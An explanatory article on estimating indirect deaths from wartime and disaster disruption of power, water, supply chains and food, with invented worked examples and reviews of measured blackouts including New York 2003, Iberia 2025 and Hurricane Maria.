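# Indirect deaths from wartime attacks on power grids, supply chains and food systems

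## What counts as an indirect death and how such deaths are estimated

Public health researchers use the term "indirect deaths" for deaths that happen because fighting has wrecked something people needed to stay alive, such as the electricity for a water pump, the lorries that bring insulin or the season's harvest. How many people die this way after an attack, and how does that number compare with the number killed by weapons?

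Many indirect deaths in war result from disruption to the power grid, supply chains and the food system. A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, transformers and local wires that delivers electricity. It stores very little electricity, so generation has to match use from moment to moment, and damage in one place can cause blackouts far away. A supply chain is the factories, warehouses, vehicles and payments that get a product from raw material to the person who uses it. The food system is the supply chain for food, from seed, fertiliser and tractor fuel to the shop. These systems depend on one another. For example, cold stores need power, and power stations need deliveries.

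An overview article, *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* (2025), attributes most death and illness in war to damage of this kind, together with the forced displacement of populations. If a refugee dies of measles in a camp, the death is an indirect result of the war, but not necessarily of damage to the power grid.

### Direct, indirect and excess deaths

The most careful definitions come from disaster medicine, in a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020). A direct death is caused by the physical forces of the event, such as a collapsing building, flying debris or radiation, even if the injured person dies years later. An indirect death would not have happened "but for" the conditions that the event created. The committee's examples include a kidney patient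 who cannot get dialysis and a person who dies of carbon monoxide from a generator during a blackout. The committee added a deliberately vague category, "partially attributable", for deaths to which the event more likely than not contributed although nobody can prove it, such as when someone with heart disease has a fatal heart attack in a shelter.

In a war, weapons take the place of the disaster's forces, so a direct death is one caused by a weapon's own effects (blast, fire, bullets or radiation). An indirect death is one that would not have happened without the attack but came from lost services, hunger, disease, cold or heat. Most partially attributable deaths belong with the indirect ones, because the only thing missing is proof that the attack caused the particular death.

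Excess deaths are the deaths observed in a period minus the deaths expected had the event not happened. The total includes both direct and indirect deaths, without separating them, and does not show which individuals died because of the event.

Both civilians and combatants can die directly or indirectly from war, though indirect deaths are easily confused with civilian deaths. A missile that hits a block of flats kills civilians directly, while a conscript who dies of cholera because the waterworks has no power dies indirectly. Mahgoub and Ferrario (2025), in *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries*, reviewed 69 studies of wars from Afghanistan to Libya and found that 26 did not specify whether they covered civilians, combatants or both.

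Official counts of certified deaths include only some indirect deaths, because a doctor, coroner or medical examiner has to link each death to the event. The link is easy to establish for a crushed skull. But a heart attack on the fourth day of a blackout looks like any other heart attack, and the certifier may have no evidence of whether the power cut contributed to it. Certified counts therefore run low, sometimes by a wide margin. Puerto Rico's government first put the toll of Hurricane Maria at 64 and later accepted an estimate of 2,975.

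The attacker's intention is a third source of confusion, and the official definitions make it worse. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which sets the rules for counting war deaths under the UN's development goals, classifies intentional killing by starvation as a direct death. It does the same for a death that results when someone stops an ambulance at a checkpoint. But if a person starves because the war has shrunk the harvest, that death is indirect. Two people can die of the same hunger in the same city and be counted differently because of what a commander intended. For studying what infrastructure failure does to people, it is better to classify deaths by mechanism, which makes both of these deaths indirect.

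### A worked example

Checchi, Testa and colleagues (2022), in *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality*, write the subtraction for wars and famines like this:

excess deaths = (actual death rate × actual population) − (expected death rate × expected population)

The expected terms describe a world without the crisis, which nobody observed. That is where most of the trouble comes from.

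In an invented region of 1.2 million people, 10 in every 1,000 die in a normal year, which is 12,000 deaths a year or 1,000 in an average month. On 1 January missiles knock out the region's power. By the end of the month 1,600 people have died, 100 of them killed directly by the missiles. The excess is 1,600 minus 1,000, or 600 deaths. Subtracting the 100 direct deaths leaves 500 indirect deaths.

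But more people die in winter. If past Januaries averaged 1,150 deaths, the excess falls to 450. If a tenth of the residents fled on the first day, the 1,600 deaths occurred among the remaining 1.08 million, where 1,035 would be normal, and the excess rises to 565. This figure leaves out any deaths among those who fled. The estimate also depends on when counting stops. Suppose that nobody flees, and that 1,300 people die in February against a usual 1,100, and 950 in March against a usual 1,050. The last column below gives the indirect share, which is indirect deaths divided by all deaths the war caused.

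| Period | Baseline | Observed | Expected | Excess | Indirect | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Average month | 1,600 | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 83% |
| January | Past Januaries | 1,600 | 1,150 | 450 | 350 | 78% |
| January | Past Januaries, a tenth of residents gone | 1,600 | 1,035 | 565 | 465 | 82% |
| January and February | Same months in past years | 2,900 | 2,250 | 650 | 550 | 85% |
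| January to March | Same months in past years | 3,850 | 3,300 | 550 | 450 | 82% |

The estimated number of indirect deaths ranges from 350 to 550, depending on choices that a reasonable analyst could make either way. The indirect share of all deaths varies much less with those choices, but it is sensitive to the count of direct deaths. If the missiles had actually killed 200 people, the share in the bottom row would be 64 percent.

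Real baselines cause the same difficulty. In *Estimating excess deaths in the UK* (2024), Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) replaced a five-year average with a model that allows for population growth, ageing and trends in death rates. For the same recorded deaths, the new model reduced the estimated excess in 2023 from 31,442 to 10,994. The 2019 estimate changed from 6,006 more deaths than expected to 34,408 fewer. Nafilyan (2025), writing for the ONS in *Excess deaths*, explains that no single true measure exists because excess deaths are estimated rather than counted. For 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the two methods gave 84,064 and 76,412, a difference of 9 percent. The choice of baseline can therefore eliminate a modest estimated death toll, but it has little effect on a catastrophic one.

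### Mortality displacement

March in the example had 100 fewer deaths than usual. One explanation is mortality displacement: the blackout killed some very frail people who would have died within weeks anyway, so fewer were left to die in March. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, measure it as the later shortfall divided by the earlier excess, which here is 100 out of 650, or 15 percent. The attack still killed those 100 people. The figure of 650 approximates how many died early, and 550 how many more were dead by the end of March than would have been otherwise. Both are legitimate answers, to different questions. (A mild March could also produce the dip, which is why a shortfall alone doesn't prove displacement.)

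The size of the displacement seems to depend on the shock. Among the studies of heat that *Clarifying life lost due to cold and heat* (2015) cites, estimates range from 70 percent of heat deaths in 15 European cities to under 10 percent in the French heatwave of 2003. In London, according to the review *The health effects of hotter summers and heat waves* (2017), a later drop in deaths had offset the extra deaths from heat by the eleventh day. In Delhi the excess lasted three weeks, which researchers attributed to heat killing children and others who were not close to death. After COVID-19, Chen and colleagues found statistically significant displacement in only 3 of 34 countries. England and Wales did show some displacement, with the ONS's count of cumulative excess deaths peaking at 97,749 in February 2021 and falling to 82,797 by July. An attack that cut off food or clean water for months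 would presumably kill many people besides the very frail, so displacement ought to be a minor correction. In a two-day power cut during a heatwave, it could account for most of the excess deaths.

### The indirect share in past wars

Researchers usually report a ratio of indirect to direct deaths. If the ratio is r to 1, indirect deaths make up r/(r + 1) of the total. The Geneva Declaration Secretariat (2008), hosted by the Small Arms Survey research institute, found between three and 15 indirect deaths per direct death in most conflicts since the early 1990s with good data, which is 75 to 94 percent of the total. The Secretariat proposed four to one, or 80 percent, as a reasonable average.

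The four-to-one average can be a poor guide to a particular war. The Small Arms Survey (2005) reported that violence killed the majority of victims in Iraq and Kosovo but only about a quarter in sub-Saharan Africa. According to the Geneva Declaration Secretariat, the ratio depends on how developed the country was before the war, how long and intense the fighting is, whether people can reach basic care, and how much relief arrives. A short war in a rich country where hospitals stay open might have a low share of indirect deaths. Applying the four-to-one figure to a new type of war therefore requires checking each of these conditions.

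Estimates of the total also disagree. Jawad, Hone and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, related death rates in 193 countries to armed conflict between 1990 and 2017, after excluding battle deaths. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* reports that an analysis of this kind found 29.4 million indirect deaths, about a million a year. The Geneva Declaration Secretariat's minimum for 2004 to 2007 was 200,000 a year. The different periods and the Secretariat's use of a minimum are unlikely to fully explain the fivefold gap.

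Very few studies measure indirect deaths separately. Of the 43 studies in Mahgoub and Ferrario's review that covered indirect deaths, three reported them as a separate figure. The rest combined them with direct deaths, with deaths that would have occurred in peacetime, or with both. None of the 69 studies in the review defined its terms. Most published shares were therefore calculated later by subtracting one number from another, so they contain the errors of both.

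### Three ways of estimating

Where a country registers deaths properly, researchers can work from the records. They can count the death certificates that mention the event, which is quick and gives causes of death but misses deaths that certifiers didn't link to the event. Or they can compare all registered deaths, whatever the cause, with a baseline. This includes heart attacks that certifiers didn't link to the event, but it doesn't show which of the dead would otherwise have lived. It also doesn't prove that the event caused the extra deaths. A bad influenza season in the same weeks would raise the figure too, so researchers must rule out such explanations before attributing the increase to the event.

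The National Academies describe a study of the 2011 Fukushima disaster that comes close to isolating indirect deaths. Morita and colleagues took the records of two cities and excluded drownings on the day of the tsunami and other deaths probably caused by the physical force of the tsunami or earthquake. They then compared the remaining deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Most of the excess fell in the first month. Such a study is rarely possible in war, because registration breaks down and both sides may have reasons to misreport. The UN's indicator so far includes only documented direct deaths.

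Household surveys can find deaths that no office recorded. Interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask who lived there at the start of a set period and who has since been born, moved or died. Researchers divide the deaths by the total time those people spent at risk to get a death rate, then subtract the pre-war rate and scale the difference up to the whole population. *Users' guides to the medical literature* (2008) gives the usual threshold for an emergency in sub-Saharan Africa as one death per 10,000 people per day, about twice the normal rate there.

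Surveys miss households in which everyone died and districts too dangerous to enter. Relatives may not know the cause of a death, and samples are small. According to the National Academies, Burnham and colleagues surveyed 50 clusters of 40 households in Iraq in 2006 and estimated 654,965 excess deaths, far more than most other sources. They were heavily criticized for how little they disclosed about their methods. A well-run survey can establish that death rates have doubled, but it is much less reliable for estimating the exact number of deaths.

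In long wars, there may also be no peacetime death rate to subtract. Checchi and colleagues point to Afghanistan and eastern Congo, where nobody has been able to observe one for decades. They estimate one by fitting a statistical model to existing surveys (205 for Somalia in 2010 to 2012), using predictors such as armed incidents, food prices and epidemics, and then resetting the predictors to the values they might have had without the crisis. Because the analysts choose those values, they run best-case and worst-case versions.

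Deaths from an attack that has not happened can only be modelled, because there are no records and no one to interview. The modeller assumes how many people would lose a service, for how long, and what death rate would follow, then multiplies these figures. The calculation can show what the assumptions imply and which of them most affects the total, but not whether they are true. Past events are less useful for checking them the larger the imagined attack is.

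If the invented region's 350 indirect deaths in January were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 4,200, or 0.35 percent of the population. The claim that a year without power would kill 90 percent of Americans implies a proportion about 250 times higher. For the region to reach that proportion, monthly deaths would have to rise very steeply as fuel and food ran out. They might instead fall as engineers made repairs and people moved to places with power. January's death records, even if complete, aren't enough to tell which would happen.

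## How people die when electricity, water, transport and food supply fail

Whether deaths rise or fall as an outage continues depends on what people are dying of and how long their supplies last. Losing power rarely kills anyone immediately. It stops a machine or a delivery, and someone dies hours or months later, when the buffer runs out. A buffer is a stock or backup that covers for the missing service, such as the diesel in a generator's tank or the tins of food in a cupboard.

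Few researchers have traced the full chain of events from the loss of a service to a death. Yates (2013), in *Death Modes from a Loss of Energy Infrastructure Continuity*, searched the literature for ways in which people die in and around the home after losing electricity or gas, and found nineteen "death modes". Each is a series of events in which the loss of energy is the harm closest to the underlying cause of death. Yates left out the death modes specific to hospitals and factories. The cases include a 69-year-old motorcyclist who hit a car at a crossing with dead traffic lights in Japan in 2011, and a 17-year-old who fell from a roof while trying to rob a Brooklyn shoe shop during the 2003 blackout. Yates concluded that the number of deaths is usually very small unless the outage coincides with another hazard, such as a heatwave.

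*A framework for studying mortality arising from critical infrastructure loss* (Yates, 2014) sets out a test for whether to attribute a death to the loss of infrastructure. The death must follow from a chain of four stages: an initiating circumstance, the loss of infrastructure, a hazard and a cause of death. For example, a storm brings down power lines, a generator running in a family's garage fills the house with fumes, and someone dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. Every stage must be present and in the right order, and the death must pass the same "but for" test that the National Academies use. It must also occur between two days before the loss and one year after the acute phase of the loss ends. The period starts before the loss because some people die while preparing for an expected outage.

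Yates tested the framework on 40 people who died in New Jersey in Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and argued that most such deaths occur within fourteen days of losing power. That may well be right for storms, after which power usually returns within weeks, but it can't be used to predict when people would die in an outage long enough to cause starvation.

The American, Canadian and British governments all justify protecting infrastructure partly on the grounds that it saves lives. Yates found too little research on the link to be certain that this justification is valid. *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health*, a systematic review, reached much the same conclusion. It gathered 52 reports of outages in 19 countries from the first three months of 2013, and none of the media reports mentioned health. *Critical Energy Infrastructure and Health* (Granholm, Tin and Ciottone, 2023) still described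 quantitative research as sparse. Doctors understand most of the mechanisms well, but the timings come largely from engineering figures and planners' judgement.

### The first hours

For someone who depends on a home ventilator, or on a concentrator that draws oxygen from room air, a battery or spare cylinder typically lasts for hours. After that they need a hospital, and even there backup power may not reach them. In the University of Notre Dame's *Newly developed risk chart identifies the hidden costs of health care*, a researcher recalls a boy on an oxygen concentrator in a children's ward who died during a night of load shedding (deliberate power cuts to reduce demand). A nurse explained that the staff couldn't run a generator just for that.

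Reaching a hospital usually starts with a phone call. Granholm and colleagues point out that the mobile network, the dispatch centre and the ambulance service all depend on electricity. In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) analysed a hypothetical two-week outage across several German states for the German parliament. They expect digital landline phones to fail at once and mobile masts to overload within minutes or lose their short-lived backup power. Ambulances would face blocked junctions and a growing number of crashes.

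Tall buildings add another risk. According to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, the 2003 blackout in New York stopped lifts and the pumps that supply water to buildings of more than six floors. A resident with a weak heart on the fifteenth floor would then have to carry water up the stairs or go without.

### The first days

Carbon monoxide can start killing people on the first night of a power cut. To replace the lost supply, people bring generators or barbecues indoors or heat rooms with cookers, and the gas these give off has no smell. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists carbon monoxide as a major hazard after widespread outages.

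Heat and cold take a little longer to kill, because a building holds its temperature for some hours. Heat strains the body's ability to cool itself and can cause heat stroke or worsen an existing illness. AEMO's *Power outages and mortality burden*, a discussion paper on Australian cities, reports that air conditioning has contributed to past grid failures by adding so much load. Outages are therefore more likely on hot days, when people most need cooling.

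Dialysis patients commonly need treatment three times a week, and many would die within a week or two without it. According to FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), the US disaster agency's plan for long blackouts, dialysis centres generally have no generators and instead send patients to another centre in their network. This works only if the other centre has electricity and patients can reach it.

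Farzanegan and Majdzadeh (2026) warn that a power cut jeopardises the cold storage of insulin within hours, but most insulin keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. The greater danger is that patients run out, because someone with type 1 diabetes can die within days without insulin. Petermann and colleagues expect shortages during the first week, as production and distribution stop. How many patients die in that week depends on how much insulin they have at home.

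When the grid fails, all hospital care depends on generator fuel. American hospital generators must start within ten seconds, and hospitals must have either 96 hours of fuel on site or a plan for refuelling, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Backup Power Keeps Hospitals Operating in Times of Crisis*. The best figures on how much fuel sites actually hold come from Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities*, which draws on 3,174 surveys of American sites between 2011 and 2014.

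| Type of site | Share with a backup generator | Average running time on stored diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Public general hospitals | 100% | 154 hours |
| Private general hospitals | 100% | 112 hours |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 100% | 78 hours |
| Water treatment plants | 88% | 96 hours |
| Wastewater treatment plants | 85% | 88 hours |
| Shops | 85% | 36 hours |
| Petroleum sites | 62% | 24 hours |

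A few sites with huge tanks raise averages like these, but the median across all generators and fuels was 72 hours. The surveys were also voluntary and concentrated on important sites, so ordinary sites may have less. Only 28 percent of the generators surveyed could carry the site's full load, while 27 percent powered just exit lights, alarms and similar equipment. FEMA's planners expect about 15 percent of generators to fail after 24 hours of continuous use. Diesel more than a year old forms gums that can damage the engine.

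Petermann and colleagues expect that, in their hypothetical scenario, medical care in the affected area would no longer be possible by the end of the first week without supplies and staff from outside. They write that a large number of people might die, but do not estimate how many.

### Water, sewage and disease

The National Academies note that large water pumps sometimes have no generators, and that the tanks and reservoirs that supply a city by gravity can run down once grid power has been off for more than a few hours. If the waterworks has its own generator, the taps may run for several days, with the highest districts losing pressure first.

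A failed water supply kills mainly through diarrhoeal disease. Few people in a city with a river would die of thirst, because they would drink the river water. Waterworks normally kill most microbes with chlorine, and they tend to store enough for weeks rather than months. But this doesn't protect people who drink straight from rivers or ditches, and when pressure drops, dirty water can seep into the pipes through leaks. Sewage adds to the contamination. Petermann and colleagues found that sewage pumps often have no backup power, so sewage escapes from the pipes. Treatment plants usually have generators, but when those stop, operators have to divert raw sewage into rivers. Iraq's water and sewage systems broke down in a similar way after the bombing of 1991.

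Infections need time to spread and kill, so these deaths come days or weeks after services fail. Clean water, soap and rehydration salts can prevent many of them. Losing vaccines to spoilage does harm later, because children who miss a measles dose are unprotected when an outbreak arrives months afterward.

### Does a city hold three days of food?

After Hurricane Sandy, The Daily Meal's *For Those With Power, Food Deliveries Resume In New York City* cited the head of Columbia University's disaster centre as saying that large cities usually stock two to three days of food at average consumption. Versions of this claim are common, but it's hard to find a count of food stocks that supports the figure. Planetizen, summarising an article by Siddhartha Mahanta, reported that New York's officials had little concrete data on how much the city relied on private food distributors.

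The writer Toby Hemenway objects that the figure counts only food within the city limits. Chicago also has farms, warehouses, cold stores and, on Lake Michigan, ships full of grain within an hour's drive. A city's food also comes through more than one market. According to ICIC's *Resilient Cities Require Resilient Food Systems*, the Hunts Point market handles 25 percent of the produce distributed in New York but only 12 percent of all food.

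Hemenway's objection is good when roads are flooded for a week but weaker in a blackout, when much of the nearby food would have to be eaten quickly or thrown away and lorries would need diesel to fetch the rest. Petermann and colleagues found that German food warehouses hold very large stocks, mostly of frozen food, but that very few could power their freezers for more than two days. Pigs and chickens in big sheds often wouldn't survive the first few hours without ventilation. At home, a closed refrigerator stays cold for about four hours and a full freezer for 48 hours, according to Oakland County's *Be Prepared for Power Outages*.

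Three days is a fair guess for when shop shelves would empty, and Petermann and colleagues also expect this to happen within a few days. Most deaths from hunger among healthy adults would come in the second month or later, because many households have a week or more of dry and tinned food, and a healthy adult with water can usually live for well over a month without eating. Grain is the longest-lasting buffer, since world stocks usually equal a few months' consumption, but people still have to move, mill and cook it. Infants and sick people would die sooner, many of them from infections that a well-fed person would survive.

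### How one failure spreads

This section has so far considered each buffer separately, which overstates the protection it gives. In a cascading failure, the loss of one system brings down others that depend on it, including some that were keeping the first one running. FEMA's planners map these dependencies in both directions. Power stations need fuel, cooling water and data links, while wells, pipelines and filling stations need electricity to pump that fuel. Gas and electricity depend on each other most tightly, because many American power stations burn gas that electrical equipment extracts, processes and moves.

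Power cuts also disrupt payments. Euronews (2025) reported that during the blackout in Spain and Portugal, millions of people could not take a train or pay by card for most of a day. Petermann and colleagues think transfers between banks would hold up well in a long outage, but cash machines and card terminals would not. A filling station with a working generator might still be unable to take payment.

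During China's 2008 ice storm, power failures disrupted water, railways, medical services and supply chains in the south, according to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). About 5.8 million people were stranded in railway stations during the Spring Festival rush, and food ran short and rose in price in 11 provinces.

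During a blackout, a hospital needs diesel deliveries to keep its generators running. The manager has to reach the supplier by phone, the depot has to pump the fuel, and a driver has to get to work and find a clear road. If any of these steps fails, the tank is not refilled. The other hospitals in the region started their generators when the power failed, so they will need fuel from the same lorries at about the same time.

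### Why deaths can rise faster than the length of the outage

Each chain starts killing people only when its buffer is gone. If the daily toll of each chain then stays constant, the total is:

deaths = sum over all chains of (deaths per day in that chain × days since its buffer ran out)

As the outage lengthens, more chains enter the sum, so the total grows faster than the number of days.

This example uses a hypothetical city of one million people, where about 27 die on a normal day. The power fails in mild weather and no help comes. The buffer times below are based on the figures above, but the death rates are made up to show the arithmetic.

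| Day | What happens | Extra deaths per day from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Home medical devices, lifts and traffic lights stop | 2 |
| 4 | Hospitals and waterworks run out of diesel | 17 |
| 10 | Infections from dirty water begin to kill | 47 |
| 40 | Hunger begins to kill | 247 |

If the extra deaths stop when the power returns, a two-day outage kills 4 people, a one-week outage 59, a two-week outage 298, a four-week outage 956 and an eight-week outage 5,472. Doubling the outage from one week to two multiplies the deaths by about five. Extrapolating from the two-day outage at a constant two deaths a day would predict only 112 deaths for eight weeks.

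The true curve could be steeper because these causes of death worsen one another. Hungry people are more likely to die of diarrhoea, and a hospital without water can't treat them. Deaths would also continue after power returned, because people would already be infected.

Deaths could also rise more slowly as an outage continues. The number of dialysis patients is finite, so deaths from lost dialysis stop once those patients have died or left the city. People also leave, dig latrines and learn to boil water. Domestic Preparedness reports that hospitals in the Bosnian war of the 1990s had to adapt to working without electricity within three to five days, and that they carried on with supplies from the military and aid agencies and, in some places, a few hours of power a day. The formula supports a faster-than-proportional rise in deaths only while new buffers keep running out and nobody refills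 them.

### What interrupts the chains

Resupplying backup fuel can prevent as many deaths as repairing the grid. In the invented city, if fuel tankers reach hospitals and waterworks on day 3 and keep coming, deaths over four weeks fall from 956 to 56. ASPR TRACIE's *Utility Failures in Health Care*, guidance from the US health department, advises hospitals to consider fuel suppliers outside their own state or region.

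Improvised supply can work on a larger scale too. When Lancaster, in north-west England, lost power in December 2015, engineers brought in 75 large diesel generators and connected them to local substations, according to Lancaster University's *Living without electricity* (2016). The city was back to normal within a week. It would be much harder to find enough generators for every city in a country at once, and FEMA warns that the US government has few of its own.

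People who lose a vital service can be evacuated to a place where it still works. *Patients' views of the healthcare services during power outages* describes a 2019 blackout in Berlin, when somebody cut a cable and left 70,000 people without power, and the authorities moved residents out of nursing homes. In a much larger blackout, FEMA would send resources to keep infrastructure running first to areas where power is expected back within two weeks, partly so that those areas could take in people leaving other places. Areas facing the longest outages would get selective deliveries and help with evacuation.

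Rationing makes a fixed stock last longer. Germany's plans include distributing its federal grain reserve through soup kitchens and drawing on 5,200 emergency wells. Even so, Petermann and colleagues think distribution would be very unsatisfactory, because offices, warehouses and shops could hardly communicate. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues modelled a cyberattack on the American grid in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (2024). They found that sharing food fairly might prevent famine, but a year-long recovery led to widespread famine in their model.

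Outside aid can hold off later causes of death, such as starvation, for a long time. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* reports that seven of the ten Puerto Rican communities studied had gone more than six months without electricity. Pharmacies closed and home ventilators stopped, but there was no mass starvation. FEMA flew in food and water from the mainland, which still had power, in the longest sustained air mission of that kind in its history.

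## What measured blackouts show about deaths

Hurricane Maria caused the longest blackout for which researchers have estimated the death toll. They have also studied three much shorter blackouts, in New York in 2003, around Tokyo in 2019, and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Power returned to most of these places within hours or days, so the short blackouts can show how many people die from accidents, heart attacks and failed medical equipment, but not from hunger or epidemics.

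### Three short blackouts

New York lost power at about 4:10 pm on 14 August 2003. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. The department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide.

Anderson and Bell (2012) put the figure at about 90. They fitted a statistical model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends, and compared deaths during the blackout with the model's prediction. Accidental deaths were 122 percent higher than expected (28 to 287) and deaths from disease were 25 percent higher (12 to 41). Brackets here and below give the 95 percent interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

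Of the 90 extra deaths, 12 were accidental, 38 came from heart and circulatory conditions, three from respiratory problems and 37 from other illnesses, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Counting only the obvious blackout accidents would have missed more than four-fifths of the deaths. The weather was very warm, though not a heatwave, and firefighters had to rescue hundreds of people from lifts.

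In September 2019 a typhoon cut power in 46 of 136 fire-service districts in the prefectures around Tokyo. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths in those districts with deaths in districts that kept their power, before and after the storm. Hot weather across a whole prefecture on a given day would have affected both groups, so it should not distort the comparison. Over the first three days, deaths rose 11 percent more (2 to 22) in the districts that lost power. After that the difference largely disappeared.

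The typhoon itself could explain some of the 11 percent, since the districts that lost power presumably also had the worst wind damage. Local records suggest that electricity mattered more. Chiba, the prefecture with the most severe outages, registered nine disaster-related deaths and linked most of them to the loss of power. One of the dead could not use an electric oxygen device at home.

For six days, ambulances took about twice as many people to hospital with heat illness in the districts without power. But Yamasaki and colleagues found no sign that heat killed more people where electricity use had fallen furthest. Their interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, and the ambulances may also have reached people in time.

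The power failed in Spain and Portugal at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025 and stayed off for about ten hours, in mild weather. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight deaths were from fumes or fires of the kind that people can cause when they improvise light, heat or power.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that nobody had linked to the event. They trained three models on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024 and kept the one that best predicted deaths in early 2025. They then used it to estimate how many people would have died in the week of the blackout if the power had stayed on.

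| Excess deaths | Day of the blackout | First three days | First seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 14 (−59 to 80) | 167 (28 to 300) | 72 (−202 to 319) |
| Portugal | −32 (−71 to 4) | 6 (−65 to 73) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

Only the three-day figure for Spain is clearly above zero. More than half of that excess was among women aged 85 and over (98 deaths, 21 to 167).

A separate estimate for Spain is similar but not statistically significant. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used the country's routine monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths over the same three days (−35 to 330). The two teams analysed largely the same deaths, so the second result does little to confirm the first. They also differ on who died, with García-García and colleagues finding the largest excess among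 people aged 65 to 84. Konstantinoudis and Riou describe their 167 deaths as a 2.4 percent increase, but that number is nearly 5 percent of the 3,483 deaths predicted by the monitoring system.

In the Spanish report's most useful check, García-García and colleagues compared the blackout with ordinary springs by calculating the three-day excess in deaths for 162 dates in late April and early May over six years. The blackout ranked twelfth, so about one date in 14 had an excess at least as large, usually without a blackout. Spain's blackout probably killed more people than the seven on the official list, but the data are compatible with a few dozen extra deaths or with 300.

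Mortality displacement might explain why Spain's excess faded within the week. Fewer people than expected died in the days after 30 April, but the seven-day interval is too wide to show whether displacement occurred. Anderson and Bell ruled out deaths brought forward by only a few days in New York, because the risk of dying stayed slightly raised through the rest of August.

### Why Hurricane Maria has several death tolls

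Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. By early December the official death count was 64. Later estimates range from about 1,200 to more than 5,000, mostly because researchers counted deaths in different ways and assumed different numbers of people were still on the island.

The official count was low because it included a death only if the island's forensic institute confirmed that the storm was responsible. According to *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), somebody had to bring the body to San Juan, the capital, or a medical examiner had to travel to it. Doctors also contributed to the undercount. *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a George Washington University report commissioned by the island's governor, draws on interviews with 26 people involved in certifying and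 registering deaths. Most doctors had no formal training in filling in death certificates. Some interviewees were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or might expose them to legal liability.

Kishore and colleagues did not use death certificates, partly because the government had stopped releasing its death records and refused their request for them. In early 2018 their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died in 2017. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of the year. That is an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, 62 percent above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Scaled to the whole island, the increase amounts to 4,645 excess deaths, with an interval of 793 to 8,498.

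The interval is so wide because the estimate is based on only 38 deaths. Each stood for more than 300 on the island, so three more or three fewer would have moved the estimate by about 1,000. Harvard's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) answers the question of whether 4,645 people died by giving the whole range and noting that 4,645 falls in the middle of it. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect a 50 percent rise in the death rate. The survey also missed anyone who had lived alone and died. A simple adjustment for this raised the estimate to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889).

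The George Washington University team calculated the figure of 2,975 by taking every registered death from September 2017 to February 2018, whatever the cause on the certificate, and subtracting the number predicted by a model based on the previous seven years. The calculation was difficult mainly because so many people left after the storm that the population fell from 3.33 million to 3.05 million.

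Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, calculated excess deaths with and without adjusting for the people who left. The excess was 1,191 (836 to 1,544) if the population had followed the census estimates, and 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) after allowing for the departures. The two intervals don't overlap, so the assumption about population matters much more than the uncertainty within either interval. The higher figure is better because it accounts for departures that did happen. A later review of all the estimates, cited in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, put the excess at 3,000 to 3,500.

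The survey is still the best source on what people died of. Families attributed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly a tenth to the hurricane directly. Together these come to about 16 of the 38 deaths, close to the 14 or 15 extra deaths that a 62 percent increase implies. By that count, roughly four-fifths of the deaths the storm caused were indirect, although the direct share is based on only three or four deaths.

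Households went without electricity for an average of 84 days up to 31 December, without water for 68 and without mobile phone coverage for 41. The true average for electricity is higher, because Kishore and colleagues used the lowest value in each range of days that people reported, and many homes still had no power at the time of the interview. About one household in seven had been unable to get medicines, and nearly one in ten had trouble using breathing equipment that needs electricity.

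### Deaths per day without power

These blackouts differ too much in size to compare their death tolls directly, so the table below divides deaths by person-days without power. One person-day is one person without electricity for one day. None of the researchers calculated this rate, so the figures are rough calculations based on their results.

The calculation assumes that New York's 8 million people lost power for one day, and that the Iberian blackout lasted ten hours and affected 45 million people in Spain and 10 million in Portugal. For Puerto Rico, it multiplies 84 days by the 3.33 million people who lived there when the storm arrived. It leaves out the Tokyo study because Yamasaki and colleagues gave no number of excess deaths.

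| Blackout and estimate | Excess deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 90 | 8 million | 11 |
| Spain, three days | 167 | 19 million | 9 (1 to 16) |
| Spain, seven days | 72 | 19 million | 4 (−11 to 17) |
| Portugal, three days | 6 | 4 million | 1 (−16 to 18) |
| Puerto Rico, registered deaths, allowing for departures | 2,975 | 280 million | 11 (10 to 12) |
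| Puerto Rico, registered deaths, census population | 1,191 | 280 million | 4 (3 to 6) |
| Puerto Rico, household survey | 4,645 | 280 million | 17 (3 to 30) |

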